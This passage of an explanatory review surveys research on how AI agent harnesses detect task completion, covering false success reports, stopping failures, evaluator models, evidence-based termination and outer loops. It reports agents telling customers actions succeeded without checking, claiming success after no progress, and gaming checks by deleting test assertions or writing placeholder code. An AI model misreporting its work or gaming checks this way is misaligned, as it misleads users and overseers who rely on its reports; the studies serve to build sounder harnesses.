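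That is 36 percent of failures but only 6 percent of all runs. How far a customer should trust the message "Your refund has been processed" depends instead on the share of such claims that are false. If every successful run also ended with such a claim, that share would be about 7 percent.

The share of failures that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In Qwen's false successes, the model typically reasoned that the action should have worked, then told the customer that it had, without checking.

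False success also varied with the kind of task. It made up almost half of failures in airline and retail tasks, where only the agent can change the records, but 3 percent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. The customer's ability to check may well discourage false claims, but Advani had only one such domain, with 15 cases, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

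These labels came from searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been cancelled", and they matched a human reader's labels in 91.5 percent of 200 cases. Advani also used data from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, which needs no such search because some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Among 1,879 failed runs with such a record, 75.8 percent recorded success. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the count leaves out 3,120 runs that recorded nothing. False success was most common on the easiest tasks, at 88.2 percent of failures. On those tasks, agents that falsely recorded success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that recorded failure.

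Newer models do better, though not uniformly. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents write code to control a simulated two-armed robot. Each agent made three attempts at 25 tasks and could end an attempt by calling `done` and stating whether it had succeeded. A hidden program checked the outcome, but the agent never saw the result.

| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
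|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| – agent claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| – agent admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| – agent claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| – agent made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Share of success claims that were true | 95% | 73% | 73% |

The agents almost never denied a real success, so most of the wrong claims came from failed attempts. Every attempt in the table without a claim had hit a limit on tool calls or time, so those attempts are not evidence of how well the model judges. The comparison between Astra and Opus doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, but Opus's claims were equally reliable in two different harnesses, which suggests that most of the difference comes from the model.

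### Finished, but still running

Most benchmarks can't show a termination miss, because they record only whether the task succeeded. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built one that can. In their simulated houses, an agent receives a camera image at each step and no confirmation that an action worked. It must end each episode with a report, such as "success" or "the lamp is on". Every episode gets two scores:

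*W* = 1 if the world is in the required state at the end

*B* = 1 if *W* = 1 and the agent's final report is correct

The difference between the average scores, *W* − *B*, is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but failed to report it correctly.

Two models with nearly the same *W* could have very different values of *B*. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the required state in 40.4 percent of episodes, and both reached it and reported correctly in 37.1 percent. For InternVL3.5-38B, the figures were 39.9 and 17.4 percent. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting anything, mostly by walking around the house. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of steps in this way only four times.

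When models correctly reported that a task was finished, they did so on average within one or two steps of reaching the goal. They therefore seem to recognize completion promptly or not at all, and a larger step limit would not help a model like InternVL much.

Other models had the opposite problem. Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9 percent of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0 percent. Claude's gap between *W* and *B* was only 4.1 points because it rarely reached the goal and so had few successes to misreport. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analyzed most closely, the agent had made no measurable progress in 65 to 88 percent of false claims of success.

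An agent that doesn't stop when it has finished a task can also spoil the finished work. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software for blind users, describes an agent that had to add a sheet to an Excel file. It added the sheet but then kept adding more instead of outputting `done`. Stopping failures of all kinds, including stopping too early, accounted for 19.1 percent of the 2,148 attempts that completed only part of the task.

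### The price of letting an agent quit

One remedy for an agent that runs too long is to let it choose to stop. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this with four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. In the first, the prompt told the agent that it could exit. In the second, after every step, the same model answered a separate yes-or-no question about whether to stop.

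They measured the benefit as a fall in *redundant steps*, the steps after the last one that achieved a new subgoal. They measured the harm as *progress degradation*, max(*P*₀ − *P*₁, 0), where *P*₀ is the share of subgoals the agent achieves without the exit option and *P*₁ the share with it. A run also ended when the agent completed the task, so the exit could save steps only in runs that hadn't yet succeeded. This makes it mainly a test of how well models judge when to give up.

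Here are the results for Llama 3.1 70B in ALFWorld, the text game of household chores:

| Exit option | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 19.0 |
| Permission in the prompt | 61.2% | 13.8 |
| Separate question after each step | 70.2% | 13.4 |
| Question, then confirmation by the agent | 80.6% | 17.0 |

Giving the model permission to exit in its prompt shortened runs by about five steps and lowered the success rate by 15 points. The separate question shortened runs slightly more and lowered the success rate by only six points. Requiring both signals kept the success rate up but shortened runs by only two steps. Lu and colleagues call the losses minor, which is true of each model's best setting but not of the exit option in general. With the separate question, Llama 3.1 8B's average run in BabyAI, a grid-world game, fell from 27.1 steps to 6.6, and its success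 rate fell from 41.1 to 16.1 percent.

A poor decision to stop does less harm if another model then continues the work. When a stronger model took over from an agent that had quit, the pair did better than the original agent did alone with the same total number of steps.

### Reporting progress before the end

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can report their progress throughout a task, not only when they stop. They added an instruction to τ²-bench's telecom tasks telling the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags. The tags meant that the agent was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had nothing left to do. The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment, before reading the model's answer. The state of the environment doesn't show whether an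 agent is still gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either tag before the first change.

Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks nearly always left the tag out. The other seven included it at least 93 percent of the time. OpenAI's models show how the errors have moved from one generation to the next:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct once complete |
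|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrapper removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, wrapper removed | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The "wrapper" is JSON that the two newest models put around their replies. Astra wrapped all 1,091 replies that needed a tag, so the strict parser found no valid tag in any of them and scored Astra zero at every stage. A harness that relied on the tag would also have failed to find a valid one.

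GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were very poor at reporting their progress in the middle of a task, but most of their errors there would not have ended a run. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong tags were for a stage before the first change, which a harness would treat as "continue". The other 10 to 18 percent marked the task as complete. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, that is very roughly one false completion in every six to twelve mid-task reports, which is still far too many for a harness that stops at the first one.

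A wrong tag also did not mean that the work was going badly. In one run, GPT-5.5 solved the customer's problem even though both of its mid-task tags wrongly indicated that it had not changed anything yet.

Astra, by contrast, always named an earlier stage when it was wrong at the end. It never reported completion at the 18 checkpoints where it had correctly handed the customer to a human, or at the 42 others where the task was complete but the customer hadn't yet written something like "works" or "thanks". It reported completion at 65 of the remaining 75. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were similarly cautious, with 74.1 and 94.7 percent correct mid-task but only about 64 percent at completion.

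This caution may be sensible. The benchmark counts a telecom task as complete once the phone is in the right state, even if nobody has confirmed it. An agent that waits for the customer to say the phone works will serve the customer well but lose marks for the tag. But the keyword search measures confirmation only roughly, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that caution is the cause.

The tags did not control the loop in these runs. τ²-bench also has a mode without a customer. In this mode, the run ends when the model calls `done()`. In one such run, the task required an internet speed of at least 200 Mbps, and the model called `done()` when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of the 114 tasks in this mode, and GPT-5.5 scored zero on 30. Some of those runs may have failed for reasons other than stopping too early.

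### The same question at fixed points

Real conversations reach different stages at different times, which makes models hard to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios, half about scheduling and half about customer support. In one, the user asks the assistant to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify the participants. At each of five points in a scenario, the model receives a prewritten history and produces the next output. It should write a stage tag at four of these points, and call a tool without writing a tag at the other.

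If the meeting has moved but nobody has told the participants, the model should report that they haven't been told and add the tag for unfinished work. It can fail by leaving out the tag, writing it incorrectly, choosing the wrong one, or sending the notifications without reporting first.

In the main test, six of the seven models were significantly more accurate once the task was complete than before, by 29 to 89 points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the extreme case, reported correctly 97.9 percent of the time at completion and 2.9 percent of the time after the first of two steps. The exception was GPT-5.5, which scored between 34.5 and 58.2 percent throughout.

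Models failed differently in StageIF than on τ²-bench. They seldom chose the wrong tag, but they left it out or went straight to the next tool call. For a user who wants the meeting moved and the participants notified, going straight to the next step is hardly a failure, so the low mid-task scores partly measure whether models follow a reporting rule that ordinary agent loops don't have. In a related test, Wang and colleagues asked nine models to mark only their final reply, and the models did so 99.0 percent of the time. This is closer to what a completion tool requires. It shows that models can produce the signal when the work is complete, but not that they withhold it when the work is unfinished.

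Another experiment did produce false completions. When one step remained, the researchers removed the tool for that step and added a note that another system would handle it. The step was still undone, so the correct tag did not change. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent.

Both changes happened together, so the figure doesn't separate their effects. In a follow-up that varied them separately, each tended to produce more false completions. The models may also have used "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do, which was true. The same problem could easily arise when a developer splits a job between agents. If one agent moves the meeting and another sends the notifications, "completed" from the first may mean only that its own part is done, and the harness should not close the whole task on that basis.

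### A required marker against the no-tool-call rule

Wang and colleagues also let models run freely in the 12 scenarios under four stopping set-ups to see how each affected the work. Eight models tried each scenario six times, making 576 runs per set-up. In the first, the model had to end each message with a progress marker, and the harness ended the run if the marker was missing or reported completion. The second used the no-tool-call rule, with a simulated user to reply. In the last two, the harness checked the environment to see whether the task was complete and, if it wasn't, told the model to carry on.

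| Set-up | Task completed | Ended by a missing marker | Ended by a false claim of completion | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker required | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| No-tool-call rule | 53.8% | – | – | 45.5% |
| Harness checks the state | 40.8% | – | – | 59.0% |
| Harness checks the state and permits default values | 81.1% | – | – | 18.6% |

A run "stalled" if the model wrote to the user when it should have acted, and the user had nothing to add.

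Runs with the marker had a task completion rate 13.0 points lower than runs with the no-tool-call rule (95 percent confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4). This difference doesn't establish that the marker is the worse stopping rule, because only the marker runs had reporting instructions in their prompt, and such instructions can change what a model does before any rule applies. In a separate test, such instructions made two of nine models noticeably more likely to call a tool when they should have replied in text. The marker set-up also ended the run at the first missing marker, whereas a less strict harness would have sent a reminder.

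Much of the difference comes from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which completed 2 of its 72 runs with the marker and 51 without it, because it left the marker out in 69 runs. Without that model, the gap shrinks from 13.0 to about 5 points. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, by contrast, did 25 points better with the marker. To isolate the rule's effect, the researchers would have to give every run the same reporting instructions and have the harness ignore the marker in half of them.

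The last two rows differ only in whether the harness's message let the model use default values for missing details. In this environment, allowing defaults doubled the completion rate and mattered more than the choice between the two stopping rules.

### Poor knowledge or poor reporting?

A model may wrongly report that a task is finished because it lacks information about the task's state, or it may have that information and still report wrongly. A model that lacks the information needs a test to run or a file to reread, while one that has it needs a clearer question or a better format.

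Sometimes the model's input doesn't include the information it needs to judge whether a task is finished. If the date test's harness had no tool for running tests, the model could only infer that its edit worked. The agents in the simulated houses had much the same problem, so Chen and colleagues added two signals for when an object was out of reach or the path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reached the goal in 13.9 percentage points more of its episodes and reported nearly all of the extra successes correctly. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23.0 points, but its score for correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points, and more of its episodes ended with no report at all. The added information helped Gemini, which already based its reports on what it had achieved, much more than it helped Claude, which did not.

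StageIF has more direct evidence of poor reporting. In one version, Wang and colleagues put the correct stage in the prompt, so the model only had to copy it into the tag. The gap between mid-task and final reports barely narrowed, which means the remaining failures can't be due to the model not knowing the stage.

The same researchers also took 1,677 replies in which the model had left out the tag and asked it to continue. It then produced the correct tag 45.1 percent of the time, and almost every tag it produced was right. When asked a separate question about the stage, the model answered correctly 98 percent of the time, but the right answer was the same in every case, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100 percent.

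False claims of completion were much harder to correct. When Wang and colleagues put the same question to models that had wrongly reported completion, all 820 answers repeated the error. Deleting the earlier claim from the record made almost no difference, so the models weren't merely staying consistent with what they had written. This looks more like a mistaken judgment, or a different understanding of "completed", than a slip in reporting. The results also suggest that having a harness ask "Are you sure?" does little to help.

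A model's judgement can miss evidence of failure that is present in its internal activity. *Claim Laundering* (2026) studied models that judge whether an agent's last step took effect, using records that claimed success whether or not the step had worked. It compared each model's own score with that of a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is random guessing. The probes reached 0.74 to 0.79, which was 0.16 to 0.24 higher than the models' own scores. The probes do not show why the models' scores missed this evidence, or whether the models could have used it.

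Models miss evidence in written transcripts too. Advani asked five models to pick out false successes from τ²-bench transcripts, and none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. A basic classifier that counts words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The five models tended to treat a confident closing message as proof that the task was complete. An agent deciding whether to stop reads a similar record, including its own confident messages, and may be misled in the same way.

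Chen and colleagues point out that when the model claimed success after making no progress at all, it may have misjudged the state of the house, or it may have reported success to end the episode regardless of that state. If the second explanation is true, better perception wouldn't help, but an honest way to give up might, as it did in ImpasseBench.

This evidence suggests that when a report is missing, the model usually had the information but didn't state it, and a direct question or a required field can recover it in many cases. False claims of completion seem to have mixed causes, and no experiment here separates them in an ordinary coding loop. A developer can partly separate them by checking what the record contained when the model stopped. If the date test had run and failed, and the model still wrote "The test passes", the model ignored or misreported the result. If the test never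 ran, the model had no basis for the claim, and the harness should have made it run the test first.

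## Outside checks on completion, and loops that restart the agent

A harness doesn't have to take a model's word that a task is finished. It can treat "done" as a proposal, check the work, and either end the run or send the model back with reasons. In the ten-line loop, only the stopping rule changes:

```
if output contains no tool call:
    accepted, reasons = check(record, files)
    if accepted:
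        return output
    append reasons to record
```

In the date test, `check` could run the test suite. If the model stopped right after the edit with the missing import, the harness would append the test's error, and the model could fix the edit in its next step. If the edit were correct, the run would end without a message telling the model to look for more work.

This check would still miss the December bug. Also, if the model stopped before editing anything to ask whether December should roll over, the test would fail and the harness would return an error message instead of an answer. A loop with an outside check therefore still needs a question tool.

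### Scripts and second models at the stop

Claude Code runs such checks through *Stop hooks*, which run whenever Claude ends a turn. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook can run a script or send a prompt to a model. A script works for conditions a program can check, such as whether the tests pass, while a model can judge looser ones, such as whether the code meets the criteria in a design document.

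The `/goal` command sets up a model-based check for one session. The user types a condition and Claude starts work. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns a verdict and a short reason:

- "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance.
- "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" clears the goal and records it as failed.

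The "impossible" verdict serves the same purpose as the escalation tool in ImpasseBench, except that the evaluator decides instead of the agent. If Claude answers the evaluator several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user. Claude Code also postpones the check while a background job is running, so a turn that ends during a slow test suite doesn't count as a failure.

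The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises writing a condition that Claude's own output can demonstrate, with a measurable end state, a way to prove it and any constraints. For the date test, that might be "running test_dates.py reports no failures, and git shows no change to any test file". With a condition like "next_month works", the evaluator would have to judge Claude's closing message, and the models Advani tested were poor at spotting false successes.

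Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, likes this arrangement because the agent that wrote the code doesn't grade it. That removes one source of bias, but a second model given only the sentence "The test passes" is no better informed than the first.

### Evidence-carrying termination

A stricter harness can require the agent to attach evidence to its claim. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls this *evidence-carrying termination* and gives the final decision to an ordinary program instead of a model.

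Suppose a user asks for the Leeds branch's total sales from January to March. Before the run, someone other than the agent writes a *task contract*. It requires a single total for Leeds over those three months, calculated by adding three separate figures, and sets how much rounding error to allow. The agent then looks up monthly figures of 210, 180 and 250.

During the run, the harness keeps a *ledger* with a receipt for each tool result. A receipt records which call produced the result, whether it succeeded, what value it returned, and which branch and month it covers. It also contains hashes, short codes that change if the underlying data changes.

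To stop, the agent submits a *certificate*: the total is 640, from receipts 1, 2 and 3, by addition. The certificate also carries hashes of the task and the ledger. The program then goes through six checks:

| What the program checks | A fault this would catch |
|---|---|
| The certificate belongs to this task and this ledger | The agent reused a certificate from an earlier run |
| Every required answer is there, with no forbidden extras | The agent declared completion without giving a total |
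| Each receipt exists and its call succeeded | The February lookup returned an error |
| The receipts have the right number and scope | One figure is for York |
| The contract allows the calculation | The agent took an average |
| Repeating the calculation gives the same value | The agent reported 650 |

In the last check, the *replay*, the program adds 210, 180 and 250 itself and compares the result with the agent's. The program computes the verdict, *V*(*C*, *E*, *R*), from the certificate *C*, the ledger *E* and the contract *R*. The verdict is either "complete" or "continue". If any check fails, it is "continue", and the program returns codes for what went wrong. The agent's confidence isn't an input, so a persuasive closing message can't change the verdict.

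Liu first tested this on fixed records from 36 tasks, planting eight faults per task to produce 288 faulty records. The program approved none of them. An existing termination critic, whose shortcuts readily approve work that appears complete, approved 252. A language model that read each full record approved 56, and also withheld approval from 18 of the 36 sound records. The planted faults closely matched the program's checks, so its perfect score mostly shows that the checks work as designed.

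The second study is more informative because agents could act on the verdict. Each of 24 new tasks began either with all the evidence in place or with some missing. Liu ran each version three times under four stopping policies, for 576 runs in all. Each run allowed up to four decisions and three more tool calls. The main analysis leaves out two tasks that deliberately challenged the method's trust assumptions:

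| Stopping policy | Stopped early without support (of 66) | Completed with support (of 132) | Continued when already done (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| Existing critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Model reading the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The main comparison was with the controller, which can try once to recover a stuck run. Evidence-carrying termination reached supported completions in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 for the controller. That difference is too small to establish that evidence-carrying termination finishes more tasks (the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 9.1 points), but eliminating premature stops didn't reduce the number of supported completions. In 35 runs with evidence-carrying termination, the agent never reached a supported completion.

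The method used an average of 0.9 more decisions, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller. Over 132 runs, it had 40 fewer premature stops and cost roughly 33 cents more, or about a quarter of a cent per run. The tasks were short and used simulated tools, so the overhead could be quite different elsewhere.

The tasks were all synthetic and took six forms, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. Liu tested one model setup, and the model named for the evaluations, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is now several generations old. The larger obstacle is that whoever writes the contract has to know in advance what a complete answer contains, which is easy for a sales total but hard for a request like "make this page clearer". A contract for the date test could require a passing test after the last edit, but it would cover December only if its writer had thought of December.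 The method also depends on an accurate ledger, so if a tool returns the wrong sales figure, the program will certify a wrong total.

*Proof-or-Stop* (2026) describes another such gate that controls which of an agent's claims later stages of a project may act on. The paper's evaluation covers one model family and compares variants on 24 tasks, so evidence gates are promising but still lightly tested.

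### Ralph: the same prompt again and again

A check at the stop keeps a session going. An *outer loop* can instead let the session end and start another. Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer, popularised the crudest version in July 2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum of *The Simpsons*. It is one line of shell script:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

Each pass of the loop starts a new session with the same prompt. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley describes a prompt that has the agent read the specifications and a plan file, choose the most important item, and do only that. The agent then tests the code it changed, updates the plan and commits the work. When it exits, the shell starts the next session. Stopping too early matters much less in this setup because the next session can pick up the unfinished item, but the script has no way to detect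 when the whole project is done.

The new session has none of the old conversation, so it relies on the specifications, the plan, a file on how to build and run the project, and the code. Huntley also has the agent write down why each test exists, since a later session won't have the reasoning and might delete a test that still matters. Rereading all this uses tokens on every pass, but Huntley accepts the waste because output gets worse as the context window fills.

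Mistakes in the files carry over too. Huntley was using Ralph to build a programming language and took a month to notice that the specification defined one keyword in two conflicting ways. The plan file also becomes unreliable over time, so Huntley often deletes it and runs a separate loop to write a new one. Some mornings the code doesn't compile, and a person has to decide whether to fix it or go back to an earlier version.

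Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* packages the idea as a plugin for Claude Code, but it keeps the agent in the same session instead of starting again with an empty context. A stop hook blocks the exit and submits the prompt again. Huntley's post links to a video on why the plugin "isn't it".

Current tools also have outer loops built in. In Claude Code, `/loop` repeats a prompt at an interval, which suits recurring work such as checking for new bug reports each morning. The `/goal` command keeps the agent working until the evaluator judges that the condition has been met. Osmani notes that Codex also has a `/goal` command.

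### Anthropic's harnesses for long projects

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes two failures that compaction didn't prevent. Given only a prompt such as "build a clone of claude.ai", Claude Opus 4.5 tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context with a feature half written. Later in a project, a new session would find working features and declare the job done.

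Anthropic's remedy starts with an *initializer agent*, which runs in the first session. It writes a startup script, a progress file and a list of required features, then makes the first commit. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features, each with test steps and initially marked as failing. Every later session runs a coding agent that makes incremental progress, leaves the code in working order and updates the files. If the application is only half built when a new session starts, the long list of failing features gives the agent good reason not to declare the job done.

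But the coding agent still fills in the list. According to ericfode's summary of the post, agents often marked features as complete without testing them end to end. The list therefore split one large judgment about completion into 200 small ones, and the agent could still make the same error on each.

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness in which another agent makes this judgment. A planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator builds the application in stages called sprints. An evaluator then operates the running application in a browser, as a user would, and scores it against fixed thresholds. If any score is below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

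Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agree on a *sprint contract*, which sets out what the generator will build and how the evaluator will verify it. In one project, the contract for a level editor had 27 criteria. Like Liu's task contract, a sprint contract defines "done" before work begins, but the agents write it and a model interprets it.

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on a request for a retro game maker, using Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and the harness took six hours and cost $200, according to yx-yan's summary. The single agent's application looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to any input. The harness produced a working game, though it had some rough physics and a wall too high to jump. The comparison used only one run of each, and the harness also had a planner and far more computation, so its evaluator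 may not account for all of the difference.

The evaluator also needed a lot of tuning. In early runs, it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt. Anthropic reports that making a separate evaluator skeptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

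With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished a build. Building a music production program this way took about four hours and $124. In its first report, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in its second, it found that the record button didn't record. Anthropic found the evaluator an unnecessary expense for simpler parts that the new model could already build reliably.

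Anthropic also changed how the harness handled context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, even after compaction, so the earlier harness cleared the context and gave the next agent a written handoff. Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, so the March harness used one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this case to argue that developers should keep retesting a harness's assumptions, since a fix for one model can be useless for the next.

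A third Anthropic project used an endless loop again. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini describes running 16 agents on Opus 4.6, each in a shell loop much like Ralph. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

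These loops preserve different things from one pass to the next:

| Loop | What starts the next pass | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Huntley's Ralph | The agent exits | Specifications, plan, build notes, code and its history |
| Ralph Loop plugin | The agent tries to exit | The conversation, code and its history |
| `/goal` | The evaluator returns "not yet met" | The conversation, files and the evaluator's reason |
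| Anthropic, November 2025 | A new session begins | Feature list, progress file, startup script, code and its history |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | The evaluator reports faults | The compacted conversation, plus specification and feedback files |
| Carlini's compiler | An agent exits | Shared code and its history, progress notes, and files marking claimed tasks |

### Loops that mistake stagnation for progress

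An outer loop can keep accepting changes that don't help. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, call this a "progress mirage". They had an agent edit a website to increase signups, with six attempts per run. A simulator that the agent couldn't reach calculated how many visitors would sign up. A gate then decided whether to keep each change or undo it, and the researchers compared three gates over three runs each:

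| What the gate relied on | Accepted changes that didn't help | Best signups during the run | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files and changes | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulated signups | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The site started at 33.3 signups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 attempts, so no one could tell from its claims which attempts had helped. In one run, it removed needless steps and rewrote the landing page, which raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added customer testimonials and similar material and claimed three more improvements, but these changes lowered signups to 91.

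The model acting as judge accepted only 40 percent of the harmful changes, while the first gate had accepted all of them. But the judge also rejected about 38 percent of the useful changes. It had the full text of the site but no information about how visitors would respond. When Park and Choi gave it a task with a written specification, such as a form with an email field and 40 to 80 words of text, it accepted no useless changes, although the agent's own claims were still wrong half the time.

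One objection is that the simulator made the judge fail, because its designers chose how much each feature of the site affected signups. Park and Choi reply that experts' plausible ideas also often fail in real website trials. They claim only that the gap exists, not that it has a particular size, which is appropriate given three runs per gate and one agent model.

A model can judge whether a `/goal` condition has been met when the conversation contains the evidence. A condition about passing tests is suitable because the test results appear there, but a condition about signups would need a tool that fetches the count. Keeping the best version also matters. Anthropic's engineer ran 5 to 15 rounds of feedback on website designs and regularly preferred a middle version to the last. A loop that returns only its final output would have discarded those middle versions.

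### Satisfying the check instead of the task

An agent can also pass an outside check without doing the intended work. In the date test, the agent could make the harness accept its work by deleting the assertion about 28 February. Huntley's agents often wrote placeholder code that compiled but did little, which Huntley blames on training that rewards code for compiling. Carlini's agents couldn't make part of the Linux startup code small enough, so their compiler calls GCC, an established compiler, for that step. Carlini concludes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect", or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

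Repetition makes a weak check weaker. Let *c* be the chance that an attempt is correct and *a* the chance that the check accepts an incorrect one. If correct work always passes and the loop repeats until something does, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

(1 − *c*)*a* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*)

With *a* at 5 percent, about 5 percent of accepted results are wrong when half of all attempts are correct, and 49 percent are wrong when only 5 percent of attempts are correct. If the task is impossible, every accepted result is wrong, and the loop has a 64 percent chance of accepting one within 20 attempts. This assumes that attempts are independent. An agent that is told why each attempt was rejected might improve its work, or it might sooner produce a wrong result that the check accepts.

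One defense is to keep the check out of the agent's reach. The harness can run its own copy of the tests, and Liu's agents can't edit the contract. Park and Choi went further and put the simulator on a separate network, then confirmed before each run that the agent couldn't reach it. Isolation prevents tampering, but the check can still measure the wrong thing. Park and Choi's simulator counted every signup equally, so it rewarded the agent for removing email verification, even though the model acting as judge had objected that this would only add unverified accounts.

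It is less clear how much hidden tests add. Park and Choi discuss *SpecBench*, which found that the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests grows with the length of the task. They also discuss *EvilGenie*, where a model reading the code caught most cheating and hidden tests added little. A harness can use both, since a test exposes wrong behavior in code that looks plausible, and a reader may notice code that special-cases the test.

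### Code that works but nobody understands

Code can pass every check and still be bad. Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, argues that current models write code that is too defensive and too complicated. They respond to a local failure by adding a local safeguard instead of redesigning the program so that the failure can't happen. An outer loop makes this worse, because each pass can add another safeguard until the program looks robust but nobody can explain it. Ronacher, an experienced software engineer, has had little success using such loops for code that has to last.

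Huntley answers the worry about maintenance by arguing that if agents maintain the code, people don't need to find it readable, and more loops can fix whatever goes wrong. Carlini's project partly supports this. One agent merged duplicate code, another criticized the design, and Carlini judged the result reasonable, though well below an expert's standard. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the compiler and was generally impressed. But Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship become more important when AI writes the code.

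The same project also suggests that more loops can't fix everything. Near the end, new features and repairs frequently broke parts that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to remove several remaining limitations but didn't fully succeed. Stricter automatic testing helped, but an agent still has to understand a program well enough to change it safely.

Ronacher has still found that outer loops work very well for translating a program into another language, searching for faster code, scanning for security flaws and exploring research questions. In a translation, the original program shows what the new one should do. In the other cases, people often keep the finding and throw the code away. For that kind of exploration, Ronacher thinks a rough signal from a model is enough to guide the next attempt, whereas Carlini needed a nearly perfect verifier for a compiler that other programs would depend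 on.

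## Limits, repeated actions and runaway loops

If a model keeps running the test after it has passed, the run never ends under the no-tool-call rule, because every output contains a tool call. A completion tool doesn't help if the model never calls it, and a verifier whose check can never pass will send the model back forever. To guarantee that the run ends, the harness needs a limit that applies whatever the model does.

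A cap of *N* steps stops a run at step *N* if it hasn't already ended, so even a run that would otherwise continue forever must end. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) proves this for a loop that drafts and revises answers. The counter rises by one each round and no setting can switch off the cap, so the loop must end by the last permitted round. The cap limits the number of rounds but not how long each one takes. A command that waits for a keypress could block a single step forever, so the harness also needs a time limit on each tool run.

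### Unbounded loops in published code

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched public code for agents without such a limit. They define an *infinite agentic loop* as a failure in which a feedback path "repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound". A feedback path is any route by which the result of one step leads to another model call or tool run. Without its cap in line 2, the ten-line loop would meet this definition even if it nearly always ended by itself, because an exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a bound.

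The tool IAL-Scan reads source code without running it. Because frameworks express model calls, tool runs, growing records and limits differently, it first translates each program into a common description of them. It then looks for cycles that can keep calling a model or adding to a record, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle, since a cap on an inner agent isn't enough if an outer loop can restart that agent indefinitely.

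Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 Python repositories that use eight agent frameworks. The code analysis found 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74. Human reviewers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9 percent. In the other six cases, the tool had missed a limit in the program, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

The two most common patterns were retries without a limit (17 cases) and tool-calling loops without a limit (16 cases). Hou and colleagues illustrate the tool-calling pattern with code from an NVIDIA virtual assistant, which calls a model that can request tools and asks again if the reply is empty. In simplified form:

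```
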